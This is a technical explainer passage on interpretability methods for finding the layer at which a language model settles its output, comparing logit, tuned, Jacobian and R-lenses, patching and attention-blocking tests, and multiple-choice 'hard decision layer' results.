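# At which layers a language model settles its output, and whether late layers go back to the prompt

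## What does it mean for a layered model to decide on an output?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. For each piece, it scores every candidate in its vocabulary and adds one with a high score to the text. Nearly all such models are transformers, which pass their input through a stack of layers. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, has 28 layers, and the much larger GPT-3 has 96. The scores used to choose the text come from the top layer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs, want to know by which layer the output is settled. If the upper layers add nothing to an answer, software could skip them to save computing time, and a monitor could detect a refusal or falsehood before any of it appears as text.

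To find where a model "decides" on an output, researchers choose a test, apply it at each layer, and report the layer from which the eventual output passes. This is the commitment layer under that test, and another test may well give a different one. The word "decide" is loose because a standard transformer has no component that makes decisions, and every layer runs on every token regardless of what earlier layers have computed.

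### The parts of a transformer

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and different models split it differently. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026), a paper presenting a teaching tool for interpretability. The model then looks up a vector for each token, a list of thousands of numbers, and the layers process these vectors. Northeastern University's *Week 1*, a course page on interpretability, pictures the result as a grid with tokens along one side, layers along the other, and one vector in each cell.

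The vector at a given token position is called that position's residual stream, and each layer adds to it rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every component reads from it and writes to it, and whatever a component writes stays there unless a later one deletes it.

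Each layer adds to the stream twice. The first addition comes from attention, which lets a position read the vectors at only its own and earlier positions. An attention layer has many heads working in parallel, and each head computes a set of weights that sum to one, takes a weighted mix of what it reads and adds the result to the stream. The second addition comes from the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position alone. Attention is therefore the only way one position can read another, and *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) bases its experiments on this fact. This holds only for standard transformers. Mamba models carry information between positions differently, so *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) had to adapt the same experiments to them.

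For one position, with h(l) as the state after l layers, the update is

h(l+1) = h(l) + attention(l) + MLP(l)

In most models, the MLP takes the stream as input after attention has added its output. In GPT-J, both take h(l) as input in parallel, and the form of the sum is the same. Attention in a given layer reads the vectors at other positions as they stand at that depth. If late layers "go back to the prompt", then, their heads read vectors that already contain much information from preceding words, rather than the bare words of the prompt.

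A normalisation step rescales the vector to a standard size before each attention or MLP block and again after the last layer, so a contribution's effect depends on its size relative to the rest of the stream. The unembedding matrix then turns the final vector into one score (logit) per vocabulary token, and another function converts these scores into probabilities. This happens at every position, but the next token depends on the scores at the last position, the final token of the text so far. Only that position has access to the whole input, so most of the research studies it.

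We can read a prediction from the middle of the stack because each layer's update is additive. After all L layers, the final state is the input token's initial vector plus everything that attention and the MLPs have added. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) applies the unembedding matrix to this sum. Matrix multiplication distributes over addition, so the final score of each vocabulary token is also a sum, with one term for each head, one for each MLP and one for the initial vector. The partial sum at layer l is a vector of the same length as the final state, so the unembedding can be applied to it in the same way. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) presents readouts at every layer as a direct consequence of this view. A lens is any method that turns an intermediate state into scores over the vocabulary.

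The simplest lens treats the later additions as if they summed to zero. The algebra does not justify this strong assumption, because lower layers may write in directions that barely affect the unembedding's output until upper layers translate them. Normalisation is less of a problem, at least for a choice between two answers. The answer margin is the score of one candidate minus the score of its rival. In models that normalise by dividing by the vector's root mean square, such as Llama 2, the divisor is the same for both candidates, so it changes the size of the margin but not its sign.

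### Four tests of "decided by layer l"

The readout test applies a lens at each layer and looks for the layer where the eventual answer takes the lead over its rivals and keeps it through the remaining layers. The answer must keep the lead because, with two options, a lens that shows only noise will agree with the output about half the time. The test can be applied in more than one way. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, rank the options of multiple-choice questions at every layer, average the rank of the eventual answer over many questions, and pick the layer at which that average improves most steeply. This gives one layer for a model and a set of questions, though the answer to a single question may settle well before or after it.

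The separation test compares the trajectories of many inputs. An input's trajectory is the sequence of its internal states at one position, from the first layer to the last. The separation layer is the first layer at which trajectories leading to different responses can be told apart. Researchers sometimes judge this by eye from a plot made with PCA (principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most). More often they train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as the eventual answer, from the internal states at one layer. The probe computes a weighted sum of the state vector's entries and compares it with a threshold. Training the probe does not change the language model. Researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on inputs not used to train it.

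A successful probe shows only that the information is present. The inputs that lead to "yes" may differ from the others in wording or length, and the probe may have picked up on that difference. Information can also be present without the model using it, which is the subject of *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026). In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) compare a probe with the model's own unembedding at the last position. The two can disagree because they may weigh quite different directions.

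Activation patching tests a model by intervention: it replaces an internal state with the one from another run and checks whether the output changes. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in" as an example. The experimenter runs the model on the first prompt and stores its states, then runs it on the second while overwriting one state with its stored counterpart, and checks whether the scores move from "Rome" towards "Paris". If the answer flips, the imported state was sufficient to produce the other answer in that setting. To test whether a state is necessary, the experimenter instead copies it from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run and checks whether the model stops answering "Paris". Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

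When two prompts have the same length and end in the same token, patching the last position's vector from one run into the other before the first layer changes nothing, because the two vectors are identical. Patching it after the final layer always swaps the output, because the unembedding uses only that vector. The informative measurement is the earliest layer from which patching swaps the output. It does not show which layers computed the output, since the patched vector contains everything the lower layers wrote into it.

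The cut-off test takes something away from the layers above l and checks whether the output stays the same. It adds to the readout test when the upper layers keep running but can no longer read the prompt. Deleting those layers and unembedding immediately would only repeat the readout test with the simplest lens. Attention blocking keeps the layers running but prevents one position from reading another at chosen layers. Geva and colleagues do this by setting the relevant entries to minus infinity before the model computes its attention weights, so that those weights become zero and the rest still sum to one.

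Experimenters usually block connections in several layers at once, because information blocked at one layer can still pass through at the next. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024) gives this reason. Blocking any connections also causes some general disruption to the computation, so *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) blocks other kinds of connections in the same layers as a control.

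In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) use three interventions that differ in severity. They replace the states of all earlier tokens at some layer with random vectors of the same size, freeze those states so that all higher layers read the same version, or skip attention from some layer up. If an output survives freezing, the prompt needed no further processing, but the upper layers may still have read it, because the frozen states remain available to them. If an output survives the harshest intervention, the lost information may have already reached the last position, or the model may have had a second route to the same answer.

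### One question, four layers

An invented example shows how much the tests' results can differ. A 32-layer model is given the prompt "Which city lies farther north? (A) Oslo (B) Rome. Answer:" and outputs "A". When given a partner prompt with the two cities swapped, it outputs "B".

Suppose that by layer 12 some heads have copied a weak signal for the right option to the last position. A probe trained on many such questions can detect it, so the separation layer is 12. Patching in the partner's state at that layer has no effect, because heads in layers 13 to 17 read the original prompt and write a much stronger signal for the first option. From layer 18 on, the patch works. The state now holds something like a pointer, which is "the second option" in the patched-in state, and heads in higher layers use it to find that option in the prompt and copy its letter.

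A lens shows nothing useful at layer 18, because the state specifies an option but not yet a letter. The margin of "A" over "B" first turns positive at layer 22, after the letter is fetched. It is +1 there and stays positive to the end. Suppose a head in layer 26 then reads the option label again and adds 4 to the margin, and the MLPs above it subtract 2 because of a general bias towards "B". The full run ends at +3. If the last position is blocked from reading the prompt after layer 22, the margin ends at 1 − 2 = −1 and the output becomes "B". Blocking it leaves the output unchanged only if the block starts after layer 26.

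The model "decided" at layer 12, 18, 22 or 26, depending on the measurement, and none of the measurements was wrong. The order could have been different, within limits. With root-mean-square normalisation, the sign of the lens margin depends on a weighted sum of the state's entries, which a linear probe can learn. Wherever the simplest lens reliably distinguishes "A" inputs from "B" inputs, a good enough probe can too, so the separation layer should not come later than the readout layer. There is no such limit on the order of patching and readout. A lens may show the right letter at a layer where a patch still has no effect, if later heads would compute the same letter again.

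The choice of test also partly determines what one can ask about late layers. Prompt revisiting means reading earlier tokens again after the commitment layer, in a way that affects the output. In the example, the head in layer 26 does this if commitment means readability at layer 22. If commitment means surviving the cut-off, the same head comes before commitment, and by definition no later revisiting can change the answer. Whether late layers revisit the prompt is an open question only when one test identifies the commitment layer and a different test checks for later reading.

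### Depth and time

So far, this section has described depth, the passage through the layers for a single token. To produce the next token, the model appends the first to the text and runs again, starting at the bottom layer for the new position. Each layer can use information from earlier positions, but only from the same depth. The lower layers therefore can't use a result that first appeared in the top layers at the previous position, except through the token the model just produced.

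Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measure commitment in time. At each point in a written response to a yes/no question, they compute the difference between the log-probabilities the model gives "yes" and "no" as continuations from there. The commitment time is the first token, before the answer becomes visible, at which this difference favours the eventual answer by a set amount and does not switch sides afterwards. Their main threshold of 2 corresponds to a probability of about 0.88 for the favoured answer. The definition refers to the eventual answer, so one can apply it only once the response is complete. It also gives no information about layers. Reading the layers with a lens at one position, in turn, does not show whether a preference will hold three sentences later.

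The distinction matters most when the output of interest is not a single token. Agreeing, lying and declining are response directions, and each can be worded in many ways. The first word often doesn't show which direction the response will take. "I" can open "I agree" as well as "I can't help with that", so the layer at which "I" becomes the most likely token doesn't show which of the two will follow. The four tests then need other measures. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, score a preference for French over English by the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones. A probe can be trained on labels that describe the whole response. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) trains one probe for whether the model will stand by an answer or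 abstain, and another for whether the answer is correct. With patching or blocking, the experimenter has to let the model continue writing and judge the resulting text, because an intervention may change the opening word without changing the response direction, or change the direction without changing the opening word.

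## How can an intermediate layer be read as a prediction?

The readout test needs a lens, and different lenses can give different readings of the same state. One may show the final answer, another an intermediate step, and a third a fragment of an unrelated word. The lenses in common use all end by applying the model's own final normalisation and unembedding. They differ in what they do to the state before that, as a substitute for the layers that have yet to run.

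### The logit lens

The logit lens does nothing beforehand. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in *interpreting GPT* (2020). To read layer l at some position, take the residual stream there, apply the normalisation that normally follows the last layer, and multiply by the unembedding:

logit lens = softmax(W · norm(h(l)))

W is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result shows which token the model would produce if every layer above l added nothing.

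nostalgebraist tried this on the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, and found sensible guesses through much of the stack. Where the text broke off at "GPT-3, an aut", early guesses included "oreceptor", and the upper layers arrived at "oregressive". Nothing in the transformer's design guarantees such results. Each layer could rotate its input in some arbitrary way without losing any information, and the lens would then return nonsense. The post suggests two reasons why GPT-2 mostly avoids this. Layers add to the stream, so leaving it as it is takes no effort to learn, and weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) favours many small changes over a few big ones.

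An invented example shows what happens when a later layer does rotate the state. Suppose the state has two entries and there is no normalisation. Answer A has the unembedding row (1, 0) and answer B has (0, 1), so A's score is the first entry and B's is the second. At layer l the state is (0, 2). The logit lens gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 2, so its top answer is B. The one remaining layer then adds (2, −2), which makes the final state (2, 0), and the model outputs A.

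The state at layer l may already have represented A, in which case the last layer did not overturn B. Suppose the last layer adds (y − x, −x − y) to any state (x, y). The result is (y, −x), a clockwise quarter turn of the original state. Every state that points up the second axis at layer l then ends as A, so (0, 2) already represented A in this model. A lens that applies the quarter turn before the unembedding gets (2, 0) and reads A.

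Real models show some of this drift. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared how the entries of the state vary together at different layers of Pythia 12B, an open model. Layers further apart had less similar patterns, and the pattern often changed sharply at the final layer.

Belrose and colleagues also found that the logit lens is biased. Its errors at individual positions do not cancel out over a long text, so it gives some vocabulary tokens more total probability than the model does and others less. They measured this difference with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For GPT-Neo-2.7B it was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. On the same measure, the final outputs of the smallest Pythia model they used, with 160 million parameters,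 differ from those of Pythia 12B by 0.0068 bits. Such a bias can distort estimates of the commitment layer. If a lens ranks "yes" above "no" on every input up to layer 20, it cannot show an earlier commitment to "no", even if the model has already settled on that answer.

In two other models of that period, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens often just returned the input token in more than half of the layers. It almost never did this in GPT-2, so a lens that works on one model may not work on another. Later work is also cautious about early readouts. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, uses the logit lens only on the last ten layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds that the lens's top guesses in early layers are mostly tokens outside the thousand or so most frequent. This is probably because nearly the whole vocabulary lies outside that group,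 so a readout that is mostly noise will usually give one of those tokens.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues replaced the assumption that later layers add nothing with a correction learned from data. The correction has two parts. If the layers above l add roughly the same large vector to every state, then zero is a poor guess at their contribution, so the tuned lens adds a learned vector b(l). If those layers also turn or stretch the state, a learned matrix A(l) can do the same:

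tuned lens = softmax(W · norm(A(l) h(l) + b(l)))

Each layer gets its own A and b, and the model itself stays frozen. Training starts with A as the identity matrix, which leaves the state unchanged. The experimenters run ordinary text through the model and compute two distributions at each position: p, the model's final output, and q, the lens's readout at layer l. They then adjust A and b to reduce the average of

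KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) )

where the sum runs over all vocabulary tokens v. The published recipe takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of lenses needs less than an hour on eight GPUs. On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens came much closer to the final output than the logit lens did, and its bias was far smaller. In the two-entry example, A can learn the quarter turn, and the lens then reads A.

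Unlike the logit lens, the tuned lens is trained to predict the model's eventual output from the current state, so it can give an answer before the model has computed one. Suppose the invented state has a third entry, which the unembedding rows of both answers ignore, and this entry is 1 for a type of question to which the model ends up answering A nine times out of ten. At layer l the state is (0, 0, 1), so neither answer has any support yet. The upper layers will compute the answer from the prompt and write it into the first two entries, without ever using the third. Because the third entry predicts A, the tuned lens will still learn to give it weight. The tuned lens then reads A at a layer where the model has not begun to compute the answer.

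More commonly, the model probably does use the information but still has to process it further. Take a question whose unstated intermediate step is "Mars" and whose answer is "red". Once the state represents Mars and the fact that the question asks for a colour, a trained lens can often map it directly to "red", a step the model's own upper layers have yet to compute. Until they do, no component that needs the colour can read it from the stream.

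Belrose and colleagues trained the lens on the model's own outputs instead of the correct answers, which removes the incentive to learn facts that the model lacks. The lens may still produce a prediction at layer l that the model itself only reaches in later layers, because the outputs it trains on are the product of all the layers, including those above l.

They also ran a causal test. They searched for the directions in the state that mattered most to the tuned lens, erased each one from the states of Pythia 410M at layer 18 by setting it to its average value, and measured how much the model's own output changed. The effects on the lens and on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction mattered greatly to the lens but little to the model. This is good evidence against cases like the three-entry example, where erasing the third entry would change the readout but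 not the output. It isn't evidence against the Mars case, because erasing "Mars" changes both the readout and the output, whether or not the model has already computed "red".

In the lowest layers, the tuned lens can do well without using the state. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, trained tuned lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from their employer, Anthropic. In roughly the first third of the layers, the learned matrix was close to the identity, and almost all of the improvement over the logit lens came from the learned bias b. Since b is the same for every input, the lens was in effect predicting common tokens. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* also found that its tuned lenses predicted frequent tokens in early layers, but it tested whether a learned bias was the cause and concluded that it was not. The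 two studies examined different models, so both may be right. Anyone reading an answer from a tuned lens at an early layer should at least check that the answer changes with the input.

Even a small part of a tuned lens's readout contains more than the model's answer to the question. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to three open models that accept pictures and asked whether a certain object was present. Simple classifiers could recover much about the picture that the question had not asked for, using the tuned lens's scores at each layer for the top two answer tokens, in practice "yes" and "no". Two inputs can therefore produce different "yes" and "no" scores across the layers for reasons that have little to do with the answer.

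### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues published in July 2026, also applies a matrix to the state before the unembedding. The matrix is computed by measuring how small changes to the state affect the model's later states, and is not trained to match the model's output.

Imagine a small nudge to the state at layer l and position t. The remaining layers carry it upwards, and attention also carries it to later positions, so it shifts the final states at t and at every position after t. For a small enough nudge the shift is proportional to the nudge. The Jacobian is the matrix of these proportions: its entry in row i and column j is the change in the i-th entry of the final state per unit change in the j-th entry of h(l). The lens uses an average of many such matrices:

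J(l) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(l, t), over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ at or after t

J-lens = softmax(W · norm(J(l) h(l)))

The logit lens is the special case in which J(l) is the identity. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each, but ten sequences were enough to beat the other two lenses on their benchmarks. Their default version for Sonnet 4.5 stops at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes made the readouts noisier.

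Because the J-lens averages over a large and varied set of texts, it shows which words a state disposes the model to say, now or later, across many contexts. Strengthening "Mars" in the state, for example, makes "red" more likely in a prompt that asks for a planet's colour and other words more likely in a prompt about moons or rockets. These particular uses tend to cancel out in the average, leaving the tendency to say "Mars" at some point.

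In the two-entry example, the derivative of the final state with respect to the state at layer l is the quarter turn, so the J-lens gives A. If the last layer instead adds (2, −2) to every state, a nudge at layer l reaches the end unchanged. The Jacobian is then the identity, and the J-lens gives B, as the logit lens does. The tuned lens learns b = (2, −2) and gives A. Both results are correct, since the state at layer l favours B but the model will output A because of the constant vector added by the last layer. In the three-entry example, nudging the third entry doesn't change the output, so the J-lens gives it no weight and favours neither answer.

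The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda gives a similar explanation of how the derivative differs from a regression in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic commissioned. A regression, which is how he describes the tuned lens, captures everything that tends to follow from a concept, including conclusions that later layers have yet to compute. He argues that an infinitesimal nudge is too small to trigger that further processing, so the derivative stays closer to what the state contains now.

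There is a mathematical condition under which the two approaches would agree. For a vector x with a Gaussian distribution, mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, Stein's lemma states that

average of ∇g(x) = Σ⁻¹ · average of g(x)(x − μ)

The left side is an average derivative, as in the J-lens, and the right side is the slope of the least-squares linear fit. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses a result of this type to link the J-lens to the best linear readout, and works out the error when the result's assumptions fail. They fail in language models because internal states are not Gaussian, and because the output depends on other positions as well as on the state that the lens reads. The second failure is the one that matters in the three-entry example, where the third entry predicts the answer only because both depend on the prompt.

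*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes the J-lens score of each token as the inner product of the state with a fixed direction for that token, up to a positive scale. The margin between two answers is then the inner product of the state with the difference between their directions. Under root-mean-square normalisation, all three lenses therefore choose between two answers as a linear probe would, and differ mainly in where their weights come from. The logit lens takes them from the unembedding, the tuned lens fits them to the model's outputs, and the J-lens derives them from the effects of nudges. Only the tuned lens can also shift the threshold, through b.

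A J-lens is specific to one version of a model, because J(l) depends on every layer above l. The ready-made lens for Gemma had been fitted to the untuned base model, so *Silent Dissent* (2026) fitted a new one to the instruction-tuned model for its main results. Tuned lenses have transferred well in at least one case. Belrose and colleagues trained one on LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model built from it, and the KL divergence increased by at most 0.3 bits per byte.

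### What the J-lens shows in Claude

Gurnee and colleagues applied the three lenses to Sonnet 4.5, numbering layers by their percentage of the model's depth. On the prompt with "Mars" as its intermediate step, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively later layers. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but only word fragments below 58%. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% onward, so someone using it to find the commitment layer would place the answer before "Mars", the step from which the model derives it.

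They then built six sets of prompts with known intermediate words, and checked whether each lens ranked the word near the top at any layer. The J-lens did best on all six and the tuned lens did worst. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the tuned lens, which learns to predict the model's output, because the intermediate words were chosen so that they were never the output. The tuned lens agreed best with the model's actual next token at every depth, while the J-lens did worse than even the logit lens through most of the model. The authors regard this as an advantage, since they want to see computation in progress. The readout test needs care, however, because the word at the top of a J-lens readout is not necessarily the one the model currently favours as its next token.

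The J-lens readouts fall into three bands. Below about 38% of the depth, they are mostly noise. From 38% to about 92%, they contain words related to what the model is computing, and in the last few layers they switch to the next token. The authors call the middle band a workspace, after a neuroscientific theory in which information becomes conscious when many brain processes can access it. They call the layers above it motor layers. They place the boundaries where several statistics change at similar depths, such as how sharply the scores peak on a few tokens and for how many consecutive positions the same word ranks first.

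These statistics all come from the J-lens, so the bands could be a product of the method, as the authors acknowledge. One experiment avoids this problem. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of two countries' input vectors, in varying proportions. At each layer they measured where the resulting state lay on the line between the two unblended cases. In early layers the state moved gradually as the proportions changed. From about 38% of the model's depth onward, it stayed near one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This supports a real change in processing at that depth, but it does not show that earlier layers contain no readable words.

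The most orderly readout comes from a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, on the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. At the last position, the intermediate result 21 reached the top of the J-lens ranking at around 71% of the depth. The next result, 42, reached the top about eight percentage points later, and the answer, 49, did so only in the final layers. In activation patching, the same depths mattered for the computation.

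To test more generally whether the model uses these words, Gurnee and colleagues swapped one word for another in the model's internal state. Each word has a J-lens vector at each layer, which is its row of W · J(l). They measured how much of the state lay along two such vectors and exchanged the two amounts, leaving the rest of the state unchanged. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", exchanging "spider" for "ant" at all positions changed the top output from "8" to "6". Neither animal appears in the prompt or the output. On 50 two-step questions of this type, with replacements picked at random from the same category, the answer changed to the one implied by the replacement in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

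Swapping the intermediate words took effect earlier than swapping the answers themselves, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This is evidence against the objection that the vector for "spider" may contain a little of "8", so that swapping it simply inserts a different answer. If that were the case, both swaps should work at the same depths.

Another objection is that the J-lens vector might be one of many directions that would work equally well. The experimenters built a second set of vectors for the intermediate steps without using the lens, by averaging the states from prompts that implied the same concept. They then split each vector into a part that a few J-lens vectors could reproduce and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only 10 to 15% of the vector's variance, yet swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in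 28%, and in only 6% when they held the J-lens part at its original values.

These are strong results for intermediate steps, but they don't show at which layer the model commits to its final answer, because the swaps cover many layers and all positions at once. A word's presence in the readout also doesn't prove that the model is using it. When Sonnet read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" changed the answer when the model had to name the language or an author who wrote in it, but when the model was asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

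### Replications and early layers

Nanda and two students tested the J-lens on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, using a lens fitted on 25 prompts. Its readouts and swaps worked for questions in other languages, and it could recover the intended word from a misspelling. The experiments on planned rhymes and arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes in the setup or because the model is weaker than Claude. The results on two-step questions were unclear because swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris whose vectors are closely related. The layer bands were less distinct than in Sonnet, with perhaps four or five that partly overlapped.

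In his review, Nanda accepts that the J-lens improves on the logit lens and that models keep intermediate results in a readable form. He expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce many false positives, and recommends it more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. He also notes that versions of the J-lens that measure effects on the current position alone did only slightly better than the logit lens on the Anthropic benchmarks, so most of the measured gain comes from counting effects on later tokens.

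The band boundaries are percentages from one family of models and may not carry over to others. *U-Space* (2026), which looks for signs of uncertainty inside models, follows Gurnee and colleagues in reading every model it studies at two-thirds of its depth. That is a reasonable default, but locating a commitment layer requires reading every layer.

A replication on GPT-2, by a self-described beginner, found no benefit from using the J-lens instead of the logit lens. The test used 60 prompts that were not used to fit the J-lens, and recorded how highly each lens ranked the model's final top token at each layer. In GPT-2 small, the logit lens ranked that token higher at all 11 layers tested. Its median rank for the token was between 1 and 43, while the J-lens's was in the thousands at early layers and between about 5 and 38 in the last two. In GPT-2 medium, the J-lens did better at only one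 of 23 layers, by a single rank. Fitting the J-lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 made no real difference. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved its average rank at early layers from 8,320 to 408, but it still did worse than the logit lens at every layer.

This result is mostly weak evidence against the J-lens, because the metric measures agreement with the next token, which the J-lens also predicts poorly in Sonnet, and because the logit lens does unusually well on GPT-2. The replication also did not test whether the J-lens could find intermediate steps. The stronger evidence is that the J-lens did worse at predicting each of the five tokens after the next one, by 8 to 9 nats (a unit of log-probability) in GPT-2 small, although its definition includes effects on later tokens. This doesn't refute the method, since disposing a model towards a word is different from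 predicting that word, but it does suggest that the lens has little to offer on models this small.

The J-lens also appears to miss content in early layers of larger models. The developers of a variant called the R-lens found many early J-lens readouts incoherent, full of stray punctuation and unrelated word fragments. They suspected that errors build up as the derivative is calculated back through dozens of layers. The R-lens uses the same formula but simplifies this backward calculation, leaving the model's own computation unchanged. It treats the divisor in the residual stream's normalisation steps as a constant, does the same for part of the nonlinearity in each MLP, and divides the credit equally where an MLP multiplies two signals.

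With these changes, far fewer of the early readouts were incoherent. At the word "sushi" in a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2 and the J-lens showed it at layer 14. At the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens ranked "against" first at layer 4, and the J-lens never showed it. The readouts did not improve in the smallest models, and the advantage was greatest in the largest model tested, DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion parameters). In nearly all the models, erasing the R-lens direction for the intermediate word reduced accuracy on 30 two-step questions more than erasing the J-lens direction did, so the clearer readouts seem to reflect something the models use.

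The simplified calculation no longer gives a true derivative, so an R-lens score is harder to interpret than a J-lens score. The early readouts in these examples also come from the positions of "sushi" and "aganst", so they do not show that an answer has reached the last position. They do weaken the case that the first third of a model contains nothing to read, and if a J-lens shows only noise there, the cause may be a limitation of the lens.

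## At which layer does the readable answer settle?

Multiple-choice questions suit the readout test because the answer is one of a few letters. Aravindan and Kejriwal used them to look for the layer at which four instruction-tuned models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, settle on a letter. Each model answered 100 four-option questions from each of four datasets: CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), QASC (questions that combine several facts), MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate-level subjects). The prompt ended with an open bracket so that the next token would be a letter, and the models could not write out any reasoning first.

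### The hard decision layer

The experimenters used the logit lens at the last position to track the average rank, among the four letters, of the one that the model eventually chose. A layer with no readable information about the choice would give an average of about 2.5, and a layer where every eventual choice already led would give 1. The "hard decision layer" is the one where this average falls furthest in a single step:

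hard decision layer = the layer l with the largest value of r(l − 1) − r(l)

Here r(l) is the average rank after layer l. The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would select the layer where the eventual answer loses the most ground. This must be a slip in the notation, since the rank falls sharply at the layers it reports. On QASC, the results were:

| Model | Hard decision layer | Average rank at that layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy at that layer | Final accuracy |
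|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 1.42 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 1.32 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 1.04 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 1.56 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the lens ranks the correct letter first of the four, so guessing gives 0.25.

The name fits Qwen best. Its accuracy on CommonsenseQA jumps from 0.26 to 0.87 and ends at 0.86. At layer 25, the average rank of the letter it eventually chooses is 1.01. That letter therefore already ranked first on 99 of the 100 questions, and the remaining 11 layers hardly change the answer.

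The decision is much less firm in the other models. Llama's figure on QASC rises from 0.28 to 0.59 at layer 18 and then to 0.74, so a third of the gain comes later. The true share may be larger, because some of the paper's captions describe the middle figure as an average over the hard decision layer and all later ones. On MMLU-Pro, Llama's eventual answers have an average rank of 1.97 at layer 18. Ranks run from 1 to 4, so at least 33 of the 100 answers must rank below first at the layer where the model has supposedly decided. Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest that software could remove the layers above the hard decision layer, up to 44% of them in Llama, without hurting performance on such questions. But Llama's figure on CommonsenseQA rises from 0.63 at layer 18 to 0.80 at the end, which is evidence against removing them.

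The definition also always returns a layer, because any falling curve has a steepest step. If half of the questions settled at layer 10 and half at layer 20, the average rank would fall in two equal steps, and chance would determine which one became the hard decision layer. Unlike the average, the spread of settling layers across questions would show whether a model has one decision point or several.

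Aravindan and Kejriwal describe the layer as fixed for each model, and it was in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Both exceptions were on SuperGPQA, where Granite's layer moved from 32 to 33 and Llama's from 18 to 23. Llama's final accuracy there was only 0.32, so it may have had little basis for its choices, in which case the steepest step could fall almost anywhere.

The experimenters then fine-tuned Qwen and Llama on 8,000 to 10,000 questions per dataset with LoRA, which keeps the original weights and trains a small correction to them. The layer stayed the same in seven of eight cases, and in the eighth, Llama on SuperGPQA, it returned to 18. Most of Llama's improvement became readable only above that layer. On MMLU-Pro, its final accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.65, while its accuracy at layer 18 fell from 0.45 to 0.40. On CommonsenseQA, final accuracy rose from 0.80 to 0.86,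 while accuracy at layer 18 fell from 0.63 to 0.60. With 100 questions, shifts of this size could be chance, but they don't support the idea that Llama has finished working out its answer by layer 18. In Qwen, the gains on QASC and MMLU-Pro were already visible at layer 25.

The layer stayed the same with three or five options instead of four, and with digits or Roman numerals instead of letters. The labels did change how much of the gain in accuracy came at that layer. With letters, only about 5% of Qwen's gain on QASC came after layer 25. With Roman numerals, accuracy rose from 0.27 to 0.57 by layer 25 and then to 0.77, so 40% of the gain came later. In Llama, more than half of the gain with Roman numerals came later. Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest that this is because training data contain more questions with letters and digits. They also warn that a middle layer may score another form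 of the same answer higher, such as "b" or "second", which a ranking of the capital letters would miss.

### Choosing an option and finding its label

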